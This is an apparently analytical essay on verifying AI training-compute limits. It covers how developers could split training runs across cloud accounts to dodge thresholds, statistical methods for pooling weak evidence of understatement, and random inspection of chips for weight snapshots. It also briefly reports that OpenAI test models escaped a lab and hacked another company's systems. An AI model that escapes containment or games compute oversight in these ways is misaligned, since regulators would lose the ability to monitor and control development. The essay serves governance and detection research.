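# Verifying Compliance with AI Training Restrictions When Violations Appear Only in Aggregate

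## Rules that can be broken without any single suspicious act

Proposed limits on how companies build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models are hardest to check when they apply to a total, a mixture or a rate, because a company can then break them through acts that are each permissible. Suppose a rule requires developers to report any training run of more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A developer runs ten jobs of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, each on a different cloud account, and each job after the first continues training the model that the previous job produced. Each job is only about an eighth of the reporting threshold, so the developer reports nothing, but the finished model has taken $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a fifth more than the threshold.

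The reporting threshold in this example comes from US Executive Order 14110, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes as in effect from October 2023 to January 2025. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls the manoeuvre compute structuring. It results in an aggregate violation, which is a breach that exists in a total, a mixture or a rate while each item in it looks permissible.

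### Training, compute and the people who check

The kind of AI model discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs batches of data through the model, compares the model's predictions with the data and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on an existing model, usually with a narrower dataset, to change how it behaves. Inference is using the model to produce outputs without changing its parameters.

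Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for every token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes $6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Splitting the text into ten portions of 4 trillion tokens gives the ten jobs above.

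A cloud provider usually knows neither the parameter count nor the amount of text, but it can reach the same figure from the hardware side. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second and running at 40% of that peak, would complete one of the ten jobs in about 3 million seconds, or five weeks, and all ten in just under a year. Seferis and Fist put the typical length of a training run at about 100 days, but they assume that a developer would accept up to about 18 months, so this slower schedule is workable.

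Regulators like compute thresholds because a model's capabilities tend to grow with its training compute, and the compute figure is available before the model is tested. They disagree on where the threshold should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verification schemes and international agreements. Four give figures, and would prohibit training above levels ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. Three of those four add a lower threshold, at $10^{22}$ or $10^{25}$ FLOP, above which a developer needs a licence or has to accept monitoring. One also caps the compute for further training of an existing model at $10^{23}$ FLOP. A developer can stay under any of these thresholds by splitting a run into smaller pieces. A lower threshold requires smaller pieces, which are harder to find because small jobs are far more common than large ones.

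The verifier is whoever checks compliance, which may be a regulator, a treaty body, an auditor, a cloud provider or a model provider (a company that sells access to its model). These verifiers can observe very different things. A cloud provider has the bills and machine logs but normally not the customer's code or data. A model provider has its customers' queries and the answers they get. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about states verifying each other, divides the work into confirming that a party's declared computing follows the rules and confirming that it has no large-scale undeclared computing. Current law does neither by technical means. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report about themselves. None had an independent way to find out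 whether a developer had spread one training run across several reporting boundaries.

### Totals, mixtures and rates

The split training run exceeds a limit only when its parts are added together. A cap on how much computing a cloud provider may supply to a restricted customer can be broken the same way, by a year of rentals that are each below the cap.

A second kind of aggregate violation is training on a mixture of data that has a forbidden property. Executive Order 14110, for example, set a threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Whether a dataset is "primarily" biological depends on the proportions of its contents, so no single gene sequence or page of ordinary text determines it. Other mixtures are harder for a verifier. Suppose a rule forbids training a model to guide people through a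 particular hazardous laboratory procedure. A dataset of textbook pages, equipment manuals and journal abstracts, all of which a university library would hold, could cover every step of the procedure even though each document is harmless on its own.

The third kind is a rate or share outside its permitted range. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the example of an AI company that cuts the share of its computing time spent on capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable, from 66% to 20%. If 20% were a legal ceiling, the rule would forbid no particular experiment. The same experiment would be lawful in a two-week period when the share was 19% but part of a breach when it was 21%. Unequal treatment of groups also has this form. If a model that screens job applications rejects 30% of the qualified applicants from one group and 20% from another,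 each rejection can have a plausible reason, and the discrimination shows only when the two rates are compared.

Missing records affect totals and shares differently. A total can only grow as more records come in. In the ten-job example, nine genuine records already add up to $1.08 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which proves the breach whatever the tenth job was. A total below the limit does not prove compliance unless the verifier knows that no records are missing. A share can rise or fall as missing records are added, so partial records cannot prove either a violation or compliance unless the verifier can put a bound on how much is missing. A modest random sample is enough to check a simple proportion in a dataset, provided the verifier draws it rather than the developer. Sampling is much less useful for the laboratory dataset, where the verifier needs to know whether a few documents complete the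 set.

### Why one-by-one checking fails

Ten companies might each run one job of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and stop, or one company might run all ten and carry the model over from job to job. The entries for size, duration and number of chips would be identical in both cases. A check that takes one entry at a time must therefore give the same ten answers in both, so it either flags ten innocent companies or misses the guilty one. The same argument applies to the other kinds. A manual in the laboratory dataset could also appear in the training data of a nursing college's tutoring model, and a rejection letter from a biased screening system could also have come from a fair one.

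Lowering the reporting threshold for individual jobs does little to stop a developer from splitting up its training. With a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, all ten jobs become reportable, but the developer can switch to a hundred jobs of $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP each. Meanwhile, the regulator has to read reports from every company that runs an ordinary job as large as one of the original ten.

This argument applies only to items that match permitted ones exactly, and real items often don't. For example, a job that starts by loading a half-trained model differs slightly from one that starts from scratch. But developers also load half-trained models when they resume after a hardware failure, and they load finished ones whenever they fine-tune, so this difference is far too weak to support an accusation unless it is combined with other evidence.

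Banks have the same difficulty with cash. Suppose that a bank must report any cash deposit above 10,000 dollars, and a customer with 54,000 dollars brings in 9,000 on each of six days. The practice is called structuring: splitting one reportable activity into parts that each fall below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist take their term from it. Six clerks who handle one deposit each have no reason for suspicion, whereas the bank, with all six under one name, can see the pattern at once. The parallel has a limit, though. Deposits simply add up. Ten computing jobs add up to one training run only if the model passed from each to the next, and a customer may quite lawfully train ten unrelated models in a year. (What counts toward a threshold is also a legal question, with rules of its own.)

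So the verifier needs a set of records rather than just one, a way to link the records that belong together, and a baseline for what a compliant party's records would look like.

| Kind of violation | Population of records | What links them | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total over a limit | All sizeable computing jobs | The customer, and the model handed from job to job | The limit itself, allowing for measurement error |
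| Mixture with a forbidden property | The whole dataset, or a random sample of it | Use in the same training run | The make-up of datasets for permitted purposes |
| Rate or share out of bounds | All computing time, or all decisions | The type of work, or the group a person belongs to | Normal shares of each type of work, or rates among comparable people |

Some of the records needed to detect such violations already exist. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would identify the computing use to be counted from logs of which machines a provider assigned to each customer, together with billing records and usage metrics. Providers would report a total per customer twice a year. To link use to the same customer, Seferis and Fist rely on identity data that cloud providers already hold, such as names, billing addresses, payment cards, IP addresses and device identifiers. This works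 within one provider, but a developer can escape it by spreading jobs over several providers unless they pool their records. Providers could pool records under customer codes instead of legal names, though Seferis and Fist say pooling happens only in part today. They regard the obstacle as mostly political. They estimate that fewer than ten providers can host training at the frontier (the level of the most capable current models), so few parties would have to share records.

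The baseline for idle computing time deserves more attention. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, 7% of the company's computing time is idle because of spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in service. If a real disclosure reported 15%, a verifier could not tell concealed research from a bad month for maintenance without knowing what idle time looks like at an honest company. So far, no AI company has a long public record of such figures for comparison.

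### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories held that such tools did not yet exist. The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked into another company's systems, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). In this debate, "pacing" roughly means influencing when developers reach a given level of AI capability, which is how *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the word a few days later.

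By the end of November, company and research heads were proposing their own limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for slower gains in capability. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving their successors, but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The legislation might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He also wanted common limits based partly on perplexity, but named neither a first limit nor a date, according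 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed audited disclosures of how companies divide their computing time, followed by a cap on the share used for capabilities research.

Only the last of these rules directly limits an aggregate. The perplexity limit and the waiting period each apply to one model at a time, and a verifier with access to a model could check its perplexity by testing that model alone. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this difference matters less than it seems. Under almost any such rule, a company can do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors, so the verifier has to account for all of the company's computing anyway. This argument is convincing for limits on training and on the internal use of models,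 but less so for a rule that only delays public release, since a premature release is publicly visible.

There is plenty of doubt about whether any of this should happen. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure that the benefits outweigh the downsides, but they want work on verification technology to start now because the option will not exist without preparation. Larsen and Dean (2026), who posted their cap on the AI Futures Project's blog, wrote that they were not very confident in any given detail of it. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that the US and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. At the end of November, all of these limits were still proposals.

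Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. If such a ban relied on a compute threshold, the verifier would still have to recognize the ten jobs on ten cloud accounts as one run, and the developer would have a stronger reason to split the run than if it only had to report it.

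## How many weak signals add up to strong evidence

Suppose a developer reports 100 training jobs of similar size to a regulator and understates the computation used in each one by 3%. The regulator estimates each job's true size from its electricity use, with a typical error of 5% in either direction. A 3% shortfall in one report is only weak evidence of understatement, because many honest reports would fall that far below the estimate. Over 100 jobs, the random errors mostly cancel out, but the understatements add up because they all go in the same direction.

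Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the developer complied and that any gap between reports and estimates is measurement error. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the actual one if that assumption is true. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%, a 3% gap in one job has a p-value of 0.27, so more than a quarter of honest reports would look at least this suspicious. (This isn't the probability that the developer is honest, which also depends on how common cheating is.)

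The regulator has to decide beforehand how small a p-value must be to trigger a flag. With a cutoff of 0.05, the test has a 5% probability of flagging a compliant party, which is its false-alarm rate. The test's power is the probability that it flags a real breach of a stated size, and for one job with a 3% understatement this is only about 15%. A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but also power, so the regulator can improve both rates only with more records or better measurements.

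### Adding up many records

Combining $n$ jobs multiplies the total understatement by $n$. The random errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows only with the square root of $n$. The z-score is the signal divided by the noise. If $\delta$ is the understatement per job and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error, then

$$z = \frac{n\,\delta}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

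One job gives $z = 3/5 = 0.6$. A hundred jobs give $z = 6$, which an honest developer would produce about once in a billion tries. The regulator needs only 18 jobs for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

The number of records needed to detect an understatement grows with the square of $\sigma/\delta$, so an understatement one-tenth the size takes 100 times as many records to detect. The regulator would need 155 jobs to detect an understatement of 1% with the same power, and about 15,500 to detect one of 0.1%.

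### Errors that all the records share

The formula assumes that the error in one job is independent of the error in the next. This fails if the regulator uses the same electricity meter for all of them and the meter itself reads a little high or low. An error that many records share is a systematic error, and averaging does not remove it. Suppose the regulator knows that meters of this type are typically off by 2%, but doesn't know by how much or in which direction this one is off. With $s$ for the standard deviation of the shared error, the z-score becomes

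$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2/n + s^2}}.$$

| Number of jobs | Random error of the average | z with independent errors only | z with a shared 2% error as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 1% | 3 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 6 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 60 | 1.50 |

The z-score can never exceed $\delta/s = 1.5$, however many jobs the developer reports. An unlimited supply of records from this meter provides about as much evidence as six records with fully independent errors, and the power at a 5% false-alarm rate levels off at 44%. Systematic error therefore limits how small a violation the regulator can detect. Once random error is well below systematic error, any further effort should go into improving the meter.

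The problem is worse if the regulator doesn't know about the shared error. It would then treat the average of 100 jobs as accurate to 0.5% and flag any developer whose average shortfall is above 0.82%. An honest developer would exceed that threshold 35% of the time because its meter happened to read high. With 10,000 jobs, the regulator would be more confident in its result, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 48%.

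The same problem arises in audits of AI-written text. Some language model providers add a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that can be detected with a secret key. An auditor may want to know what share of a large collection of documents came from such a model. In *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, Ye (2026) computes a p-value for each document and uses the whole set to calculate an interval for that share. The method relies on human-written documents having evenly spread p-values, with half below 0.5 and a tenth below 0.1. Ye simulated a small departure from this, in which 49% of human documents fell below 0.5 instead of 50%. The true share of watermarked documents was 5%, and the intervals should have contained it at least 95% of the time. They did so in 99.5% of trials with 2,000 documents, 71.5% with 20,000 and 0% with 100,000.

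The interval includes an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the collection grows. In Ye's simulations, the allowance fell from 0.039 per document to 0.006, while the error in the baseline stayed at 0.01. A check on real text might not reveal such an error. Ye scored 12,000 fresh human documents under three keys and found no robust departure from the expected pattern, but the largest deviations in samples of that size were about as large as the error that ruined the simulated audit of 100,000 documents.

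To correct this, Ye replaced the theoretical baseline with a separate sample of human documents, scored with the same key. The intervals then contained the true share at the required rate in every setting, although the auditor needs a large reference sample to keep them narrow. The regulator could do the same for the electricity meter by running test jobs of known size on the same machines. A hundred test jobs would reduce the shared error from 2% to about 0.5% and raise the z-score for the developer's 100 jobs from 1.46 to 4.2. This works only if the meter is off by the same amount on the test jobs as on the real ones. A developer that can tell test jobs from real ones could make the meter's error differ between them.

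### Combining evidence of different kinds

A regulator can average shortfalls only if they are all in the same units. Its evidence might instead include electricity use, network traffic, cooling records and bills, each with its own kind of error. Fisher's method, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, combines such evidence by converting each item to a p-value first. For $k$ p-values the statistic is

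$$X = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i.$$

If the party complied and the items are independent, $X$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom and a mean of $2k$. Twenty p-values of 0.15, none of which would justify further investigation on its own, would each contribute 3.79, for a total of 75.9 compared with an expected 40. The combined p-value, which is the probability that a compliant party would reach a total at least this high, is about 0.0005.

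Fisher's method multiplies the p-values and compares the product with the products that a fully compliant party's records would give. The product should not be read as the probability of innocence. Each p-value is below 1, so twenty of them from a fully compliant party typically multiply to a few billionths.

Independence matters as much here as it does for averages. If all twenty p-values came from one faulty sensor and always agreed, the correct combined p-value would be 0.15, but the formula would still return 0.0005. In that case, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would flag a compliant party 25% of the time.

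Partial dependence causes smaller errors. *Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025), a medical statistics paper, simulated combining just two tests at a 5% cutoff. Fisher's method had a false-alarm rate above 7% once the correlation between the tests passed 0.4, and nearly 9% at a correlation of 0.8. Brown's correction, which keeps the average of $X$ but widens its expected spread to allow for the correlation, brought the false-alarm rate back to 5%. If the twenty terms in the example had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, they would carry about as much evidence as four independent terms, and the corrected p-value would be about 0.05 instead of 0.0005.

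To apply the correction, a verifier needs the correlation, which it can estimate only from the records of parties it trusts. The correction also gets less accurate as the cutoff gets stricter. According to *Accurate $p$-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence* (2020), a general version of Brown's method was accurate at a cutoff of 0.05 but gave significantly too many false alarms at 0.001. A more elaborate approximation that matched more features of the distribution was accurate at every cutoff.

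Other ways of combining p-values tolerate correlation much better. One is to take their harmonic mean. Another, the Cauchy combination test, transforms each p-value so that very small ones become very large numbers, then averages the results. In the simulations of *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test* (2025), the Cauchy test's false-alarm rate at a 5% cutoff never exceeded 8%, while Fisher's was far too high when the tests were correlated. *Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent $p$-values with asymptotic robustness* (2021) also found these methods robust for up to about a thousand p-values, with some inflation beyond that, such as a false-alarm rate of 7.2% at a 5% cutoff for 10,000 p-values with a correlation of 0.3.

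The harmonic mean and Cauchy tests don't help much when many signals are equally weak, though. Given twenty p-values of 0.15, both return 0.15. They are robust to dependence between signals because they rely mainly on the few smallest p-values, so they don't capture the evidence that accumulates across many signals, which is the reason to pool them. A verifier that wants to add up many weak signals has to find out how they depend on each other.

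Pooling also gives a cheater a reason to plant records that look especially innocent. Software that detects AI-written text is vulnerable in the same way, because many detectors average a score over all the words. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, note that a few edited words with extreme scores can offset the evidence from the rest of the text. They use clipping to limit how much any one word can count as evidence of a human author. When they replaced 20% of the machine text with human text, clipping improved average detection rates for all seven detectors they tested, at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector Binoculars gained 27 percentage points when the replaced passages were scattered at random.

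Fisher's method already has such a limit. A p-value close to 1 adds almost nothing to $X$, while an honest record adds 2 on average, so one planted record can cancel the evidence from only about one p-value of 0.15. Clipping does not help when too many records are planted. Li and colleagues prove that once a text has enough edits to reproduce some human writer's statistical pattern exactly, no detector works, however long the text is.

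### When only a few records are false

The developer in the example so far falsified every record, but it could instead hide the same number of falsified jobs among many more honest ones. Suppose a cloud provider checks a million jobs a year, each with an independent measurement error of 5%, and the developer declared about 10% less computing than it used for 1,000 of them. Averaged over all the jobs, the understatement is only 0.01%. The random error of the average is 0.005%, so $z$ is about 2, which is weak evidence. In practice this evidence would be worthless, because a shared error of just 0.1% would be ten times larger than the signal.

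Looking for the single most suspicious job isn't much better. The largest shortfall among a million honestly reported jobs will usually be around 25% by chance alone, and the largest among the 1,000 understated jobs will typically be about the same.

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops a test for this situation from an idea by the statistician John Tukey. Tukey told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would give 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is higher than chance would explain. The psychologist's 11 results give a z-score of −0.43, which is consistent with chance.

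Tukey used a single cutoff of 5%. Donoho and Jin's version, called higher criticism, tries every cutoff in a range and takes the largest z-score. If $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of $n$ p-values, the statistic is

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{1 \le i \le \alpha_0 n} \; \sqrt{n}\; \frac{i/n - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1 - p_{(i)})}}.$$

The fraction $i/n$ is the share of p-values at or below $p_{(i)}$. Among compliant records, that share should be close to $p_{(i)}$. The limit $\alpha_0$, often one half, restricts the search to the smaller p-values.

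For the million jobs, one of the best cutoffs is a shortfall of 17%, or 3.4 standard deviations. About 337 honest jobs would fall beyond it by chance, with a standard deviation of 18. The understated jobs add about 87, for a total of 424. That excess of 87 is 4.7 standard deviations, so the cloud provider can be confident that something is wrong, even though only about one in five of the 424 jobs is actually understated. If it audited 20 of them at random, it would find at least one understated job 99% of the time.

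The best cutoff, 17%, is well above the 10% shortfall typical of guilty jobs. As the shortfall increases, honest jobs become rare faster than guilty ones, so guilty jobs make up a larger proportion of those with large shortfalls. Donoho and Jin show that, for weak signals in very large samples, the best cutoff is twice the typical size of the signal.

Because the test searches many cutoffs, the provider needs a higher threshold than it would for a single z-score. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) calculates this threshold by simulation. With 125,000 tests and a 5% false-alarm rate it is 3.3, and it hardly changes with the number of tests. This figure applies when the test excludes p-values below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests. If the provider includes them, a single record with an extremely small p-value can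 dominate the result by chance, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the threshold rises from about 5 to more than 31.

Higher criticism is less sensitive to shared error than an average is, but shared error still affects it. A shared error of 0.1% toward guilt would put about 25 more honest jobs over the threshold, compared with the 87 jobs that the real breach adds. A shared error of 2% would raise the number of honest jobs over the threshold from 337 to 1,350.

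### What no test can find

There is a limit to how rare and how weak falsified records can be before every test fails. Donoho and Jin describe it with two numbers, $\beta$ for rarity and $r$ for strength. Out of $n$ records, $n^{1-\beta}$ are false, and each false one is off by $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$ standard deviations. At $\beta = 1/2$ the number of false records is the square root of $n$, and near $\beta = 1$ it is only a handful. The detection boundary is

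$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34, \\[2pt] \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

If $r$ is below $\rho^*(\beta)$, the sum of any test's false-alarm and missed-breach rates approaches 1 as $n$ grows, which is no better than ignoring the data. If $r$ is above $\rho^*(\beta)$, both error rates can go to zero, and higher criticism achieves this without knowing $\beta$ or $r$ in advance. Fisher's method fails when $r$ is above $\rho^*(\beta)$ but no more than 1, because a few false records barely change a sum over all records. A test that uses only the smallest p-value does as well as higher criticism when $\beta$ is above 3/4 but misses some detectable breaches when $\beta$ is lower. Tests based on ordinary sums work when false records outnumber the square root of $n$.

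Detecting that some records are false takes less evidence than identifying which ones. According to *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014), a verifier can identify most of the false records only if $r$ is above $\beta$, and all of them only if $r$ is above $(1 + \sqrt{1-\beta})^2$. For a million jobs of which 100 are understated, with a 5% measurement error, these formulas give the following ranges.

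| Understatement in each false job | What the verifier can establish |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 11% | Nothing, with any test |
| About 11% to 21% | Some jobs are false, but not which ones |
| About 21% to 41% | Most of the false jobs by name |
| Above about 41% | Practically all of the false jobs by name |

The boundaries hold exactly only as the number of records goes to infinity, and they are optimistic for a million. With an understatement of 11%, the excess would be less than one standard deviation at any cutoff, and higher criticism would miss it. The understatement would have to be roughly 15% for higher criticism to have a decent chance of detecting it. Donoho and Jin warn that detection close to the boundary can require enormous samples. In one of their examples, which is detectable in theory, the expected score rose from 1.64 with a million records to only 2.29 with ten billion,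 short of the 2.50 needed.

A verifier usually won't know beforehand whether a cheater has spread its falsification evenly or concentrated it. Research on edited watermarks suggests that no single test is always best. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) studied texts in which only some words still carry the watermark. It found that a test related to higher criticism did better than sums, particularly against edits meant to defeat detection. For the basic version of a newer watermark called textGrain, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) shows that a simple sum is optimal at the detection boundary. A sensible verifier would probably run both kinds of test and correct for having run two.

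### Watching many parties at once

Every additional test is another chance of a false alarm. If a regulator checks 20 developers on ten measures each with a 5% cutoff, it is running 200 tests and should expect ten false alarms even if everyone complies. The probability of at least one, assuming independent tests, is $1 - 0.95^{200}$, or more than 99.99%. (Repeating the checks every month adds more tests, and continuous monitoring needs methods designed for it.)

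The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. With a cutoff of $0.05/200 = 0.00025$ for each test, the probability of any false alarm across all 200 is at most 5%, even if the tests depend on each other. Holm's method can flag slightly more tests under the same 5% limit. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/200$, the next with $0.05/199$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff.

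Correcting for 200 tests requires a stricter cutoff, which reduces the false-alarm rate of each test by a factor of 200. With 25 jobs, a 3% understatement and no shared error, the stricter cutoff lowers the power from 91% to 32%. The regulator can get back to 91% by using 65 jobs instead of 25, which is a manageable increase.

A regulator that only wants to choose whom to investigate further may accept some false alarms if most of its flags are right. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Donoho and Jin compare with higher criticism, is designed for this. The regulator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le qk/m$, and flags the $k$ smallest. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false alarms among the flags is at most $q$. Suppose the four smallest of 200 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.0011, and the rest are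 above 0.02. With $q = 5\%$, the limits for the first four are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001, so the procedure flags three results. Bonferroni and Holm would flag only one.

Both approaches need at least some individually strong results. When signals are rare and weak, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits false alarms but finds very little. Higher criticism is useful in such cases, but it needs a large number of tests. It therefore suits jobs, accounts or documents, which number in the thousands or millions, much better than the handful of companies that train frontier models.

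A regulator can also create a multiple-testing problem by trying several analyses on the same data and reporting the most incriminating one. It can avoid this by fixing the analysis in advance, which may not lose much precision. In most of Ye's simulations with weak watermarks, a single cutoff chosen before seeing the data gave intervals about as narrow as those from a method that combined twelve cutoffs and corrected for multiple testing.

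A wrong assumption about honest records does the most harm when the cutoff is strict, because strict cutoffs depend on the probabilities of very rare events. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to gene measurements from leukaemia patients and got a p-value of about 0.00005 when they assumed normally distributed errors, but about 0.01 when they built the baseline by randomly shuffling the actual measurements. Only the first would trigger a flag under the regulator's corrected cutoff of 0.00025.

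A stricter cutoff is also much harder to reach when the records share an error. With the uncalibrated meter and 100 jobs, the regulator has about a 2% chance of catching the 3% understatement at the corrected cutoff, and no number of additional jobs would noticeably raise that chance. If the regulator first calibrates the meter with 100 test jobs of known size, the chance is about 78%.

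## Random inspection and the breaches it can find

A regulator with a few dozen inspectors can't examine all of a developer's chips and computing jobs, but it can examine some of them thoroughly. If it picks them at random, the developer doesn't know which ones to keep clean. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the units (chips, jobs or stretches of a training run) are in breach and that an inspector always recognises a breach. One inspection misses with probability $1-f$, so the probability that $k$ inspections find at least one unit in breach is

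$$P = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 1% of the units are in breach, it takes 230 inspections to have a 90% chance of finding one, because $0.99^{230}$ is just under 0.1. If only 0.1% are in breach, it takes about 2,300. The number of inspections grows tenfold when breaches are ten times rarer, whereas detecting an understatement one-tenth the size by averaging takes a hundred times as many records. The total number of units hardly matters, so 230 inspections are enough for ten thousand chips or ten million, as long as 1% of them are in breach.

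The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors also rely on random samples. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) works backwards from the total that a cheater would want to hide. If each of $N$ containers holds an amount $x$, diverting a total of $M$ means emptying at least $D = M/x$ containers, rounded up. The number to inspect is

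$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the acceptable probability of missing all of them. The same reasoning applies to computing. Suppose a developer reports 5,000 jobs of $10^{24}$ FLOP each as inference for customers, but some are really parts of a prohibited training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. At least 100 of the reports must be false, so 114 inspections give a 90% chance of picking one.

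In that case the developer has to lie about individual jobs. But the developer with ten jobs on ten cloud accounts may have told the truth about every one. Random inspection can then expose the breach only if a single job or chip contains some trace of the whole run. A half-trained model is such a trace, because its weights (parameters) result from all its training so far.

### Inspecting chips for traces of a training run

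Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built the first full design for checking limits on AI training around this property. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) A large training run spreads a model's weights over many chips, and each chip updates its portion at every step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments and saves a snapshot of those weights. It also records a hash, a short code computed from the snapshot that changes completely if the snapshot changes at all. The developer stores the snapshot but cannot later hand over a different one, because it would not match the hash. The moments are random because the developer could otherwise swap in innocent weights just beforehand.

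An inspector first checks the chip's serial number against the inspection list to confirm that the developer still owns the chip, then reads the hashes and looks for physical signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer must produce a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved at intervals during the run). Training as the transcript describes must produce the weights in the snapshot. If the transcript is genuine, it shows how much computation and what data had gone into the model by the time of the snapshot, so inspecting a single chip can reveal that a run broke a limit on total computation.

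Only chips that took part in the run and saved a snapshot of it can reveal anything. Shavit's estimate of their share of the developer's chips is

$$f = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-\lambda T_m}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the size of the run in FLOP, $a$ is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day, $T$ is the length of the run in days and $C$ is the number of chips the developer owns. The first factor is therefore the share of chips the run occupies. The second is the probability that a chip has saved at least one snapshot in a monitoring period of $T_m$ days, if it saves $\lambda$ snapshots per day on average. With a snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, this probability is 95%.

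Shavit calculated how many chips the inspectors would have to sample each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The figures assume Nvidia H100 chips, and the last two rows are projections for larger models.

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Developer with 1,000 chips | With 100,000 chips | With 10 million chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
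| PaLM | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla with 280 billion parameters | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla with 1 trillion parameters | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

The run in the last row would occupy about 4,000 chips for a year. For a developer with 100,000 chips, $f$ is then 3.8%, and about 60 inspections are enough. Using fewer chips for longer helps the developer very little, because the inspectors get more chances to pick each chip. The table also assumes that every chip always runs at peak speed. At 40% of peak, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 24 inspections would be enough.

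The ten-job developer is harder to catch than the table suggests. A snapshot from before the model reached the limit doesn't prove a breach, since the developer could have stopped training there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, and suggests that verifiers aim at a lower figure to catch smaller excesses. The ten-job model exceeds $10^{26}$ FLOP by a fifth, so only snapshots from the last $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could prove the breach. The same formula gives about 380 inspections a year for a 90% chance of finding one of these snapshots among 100,000 chips, which still looks affordable.

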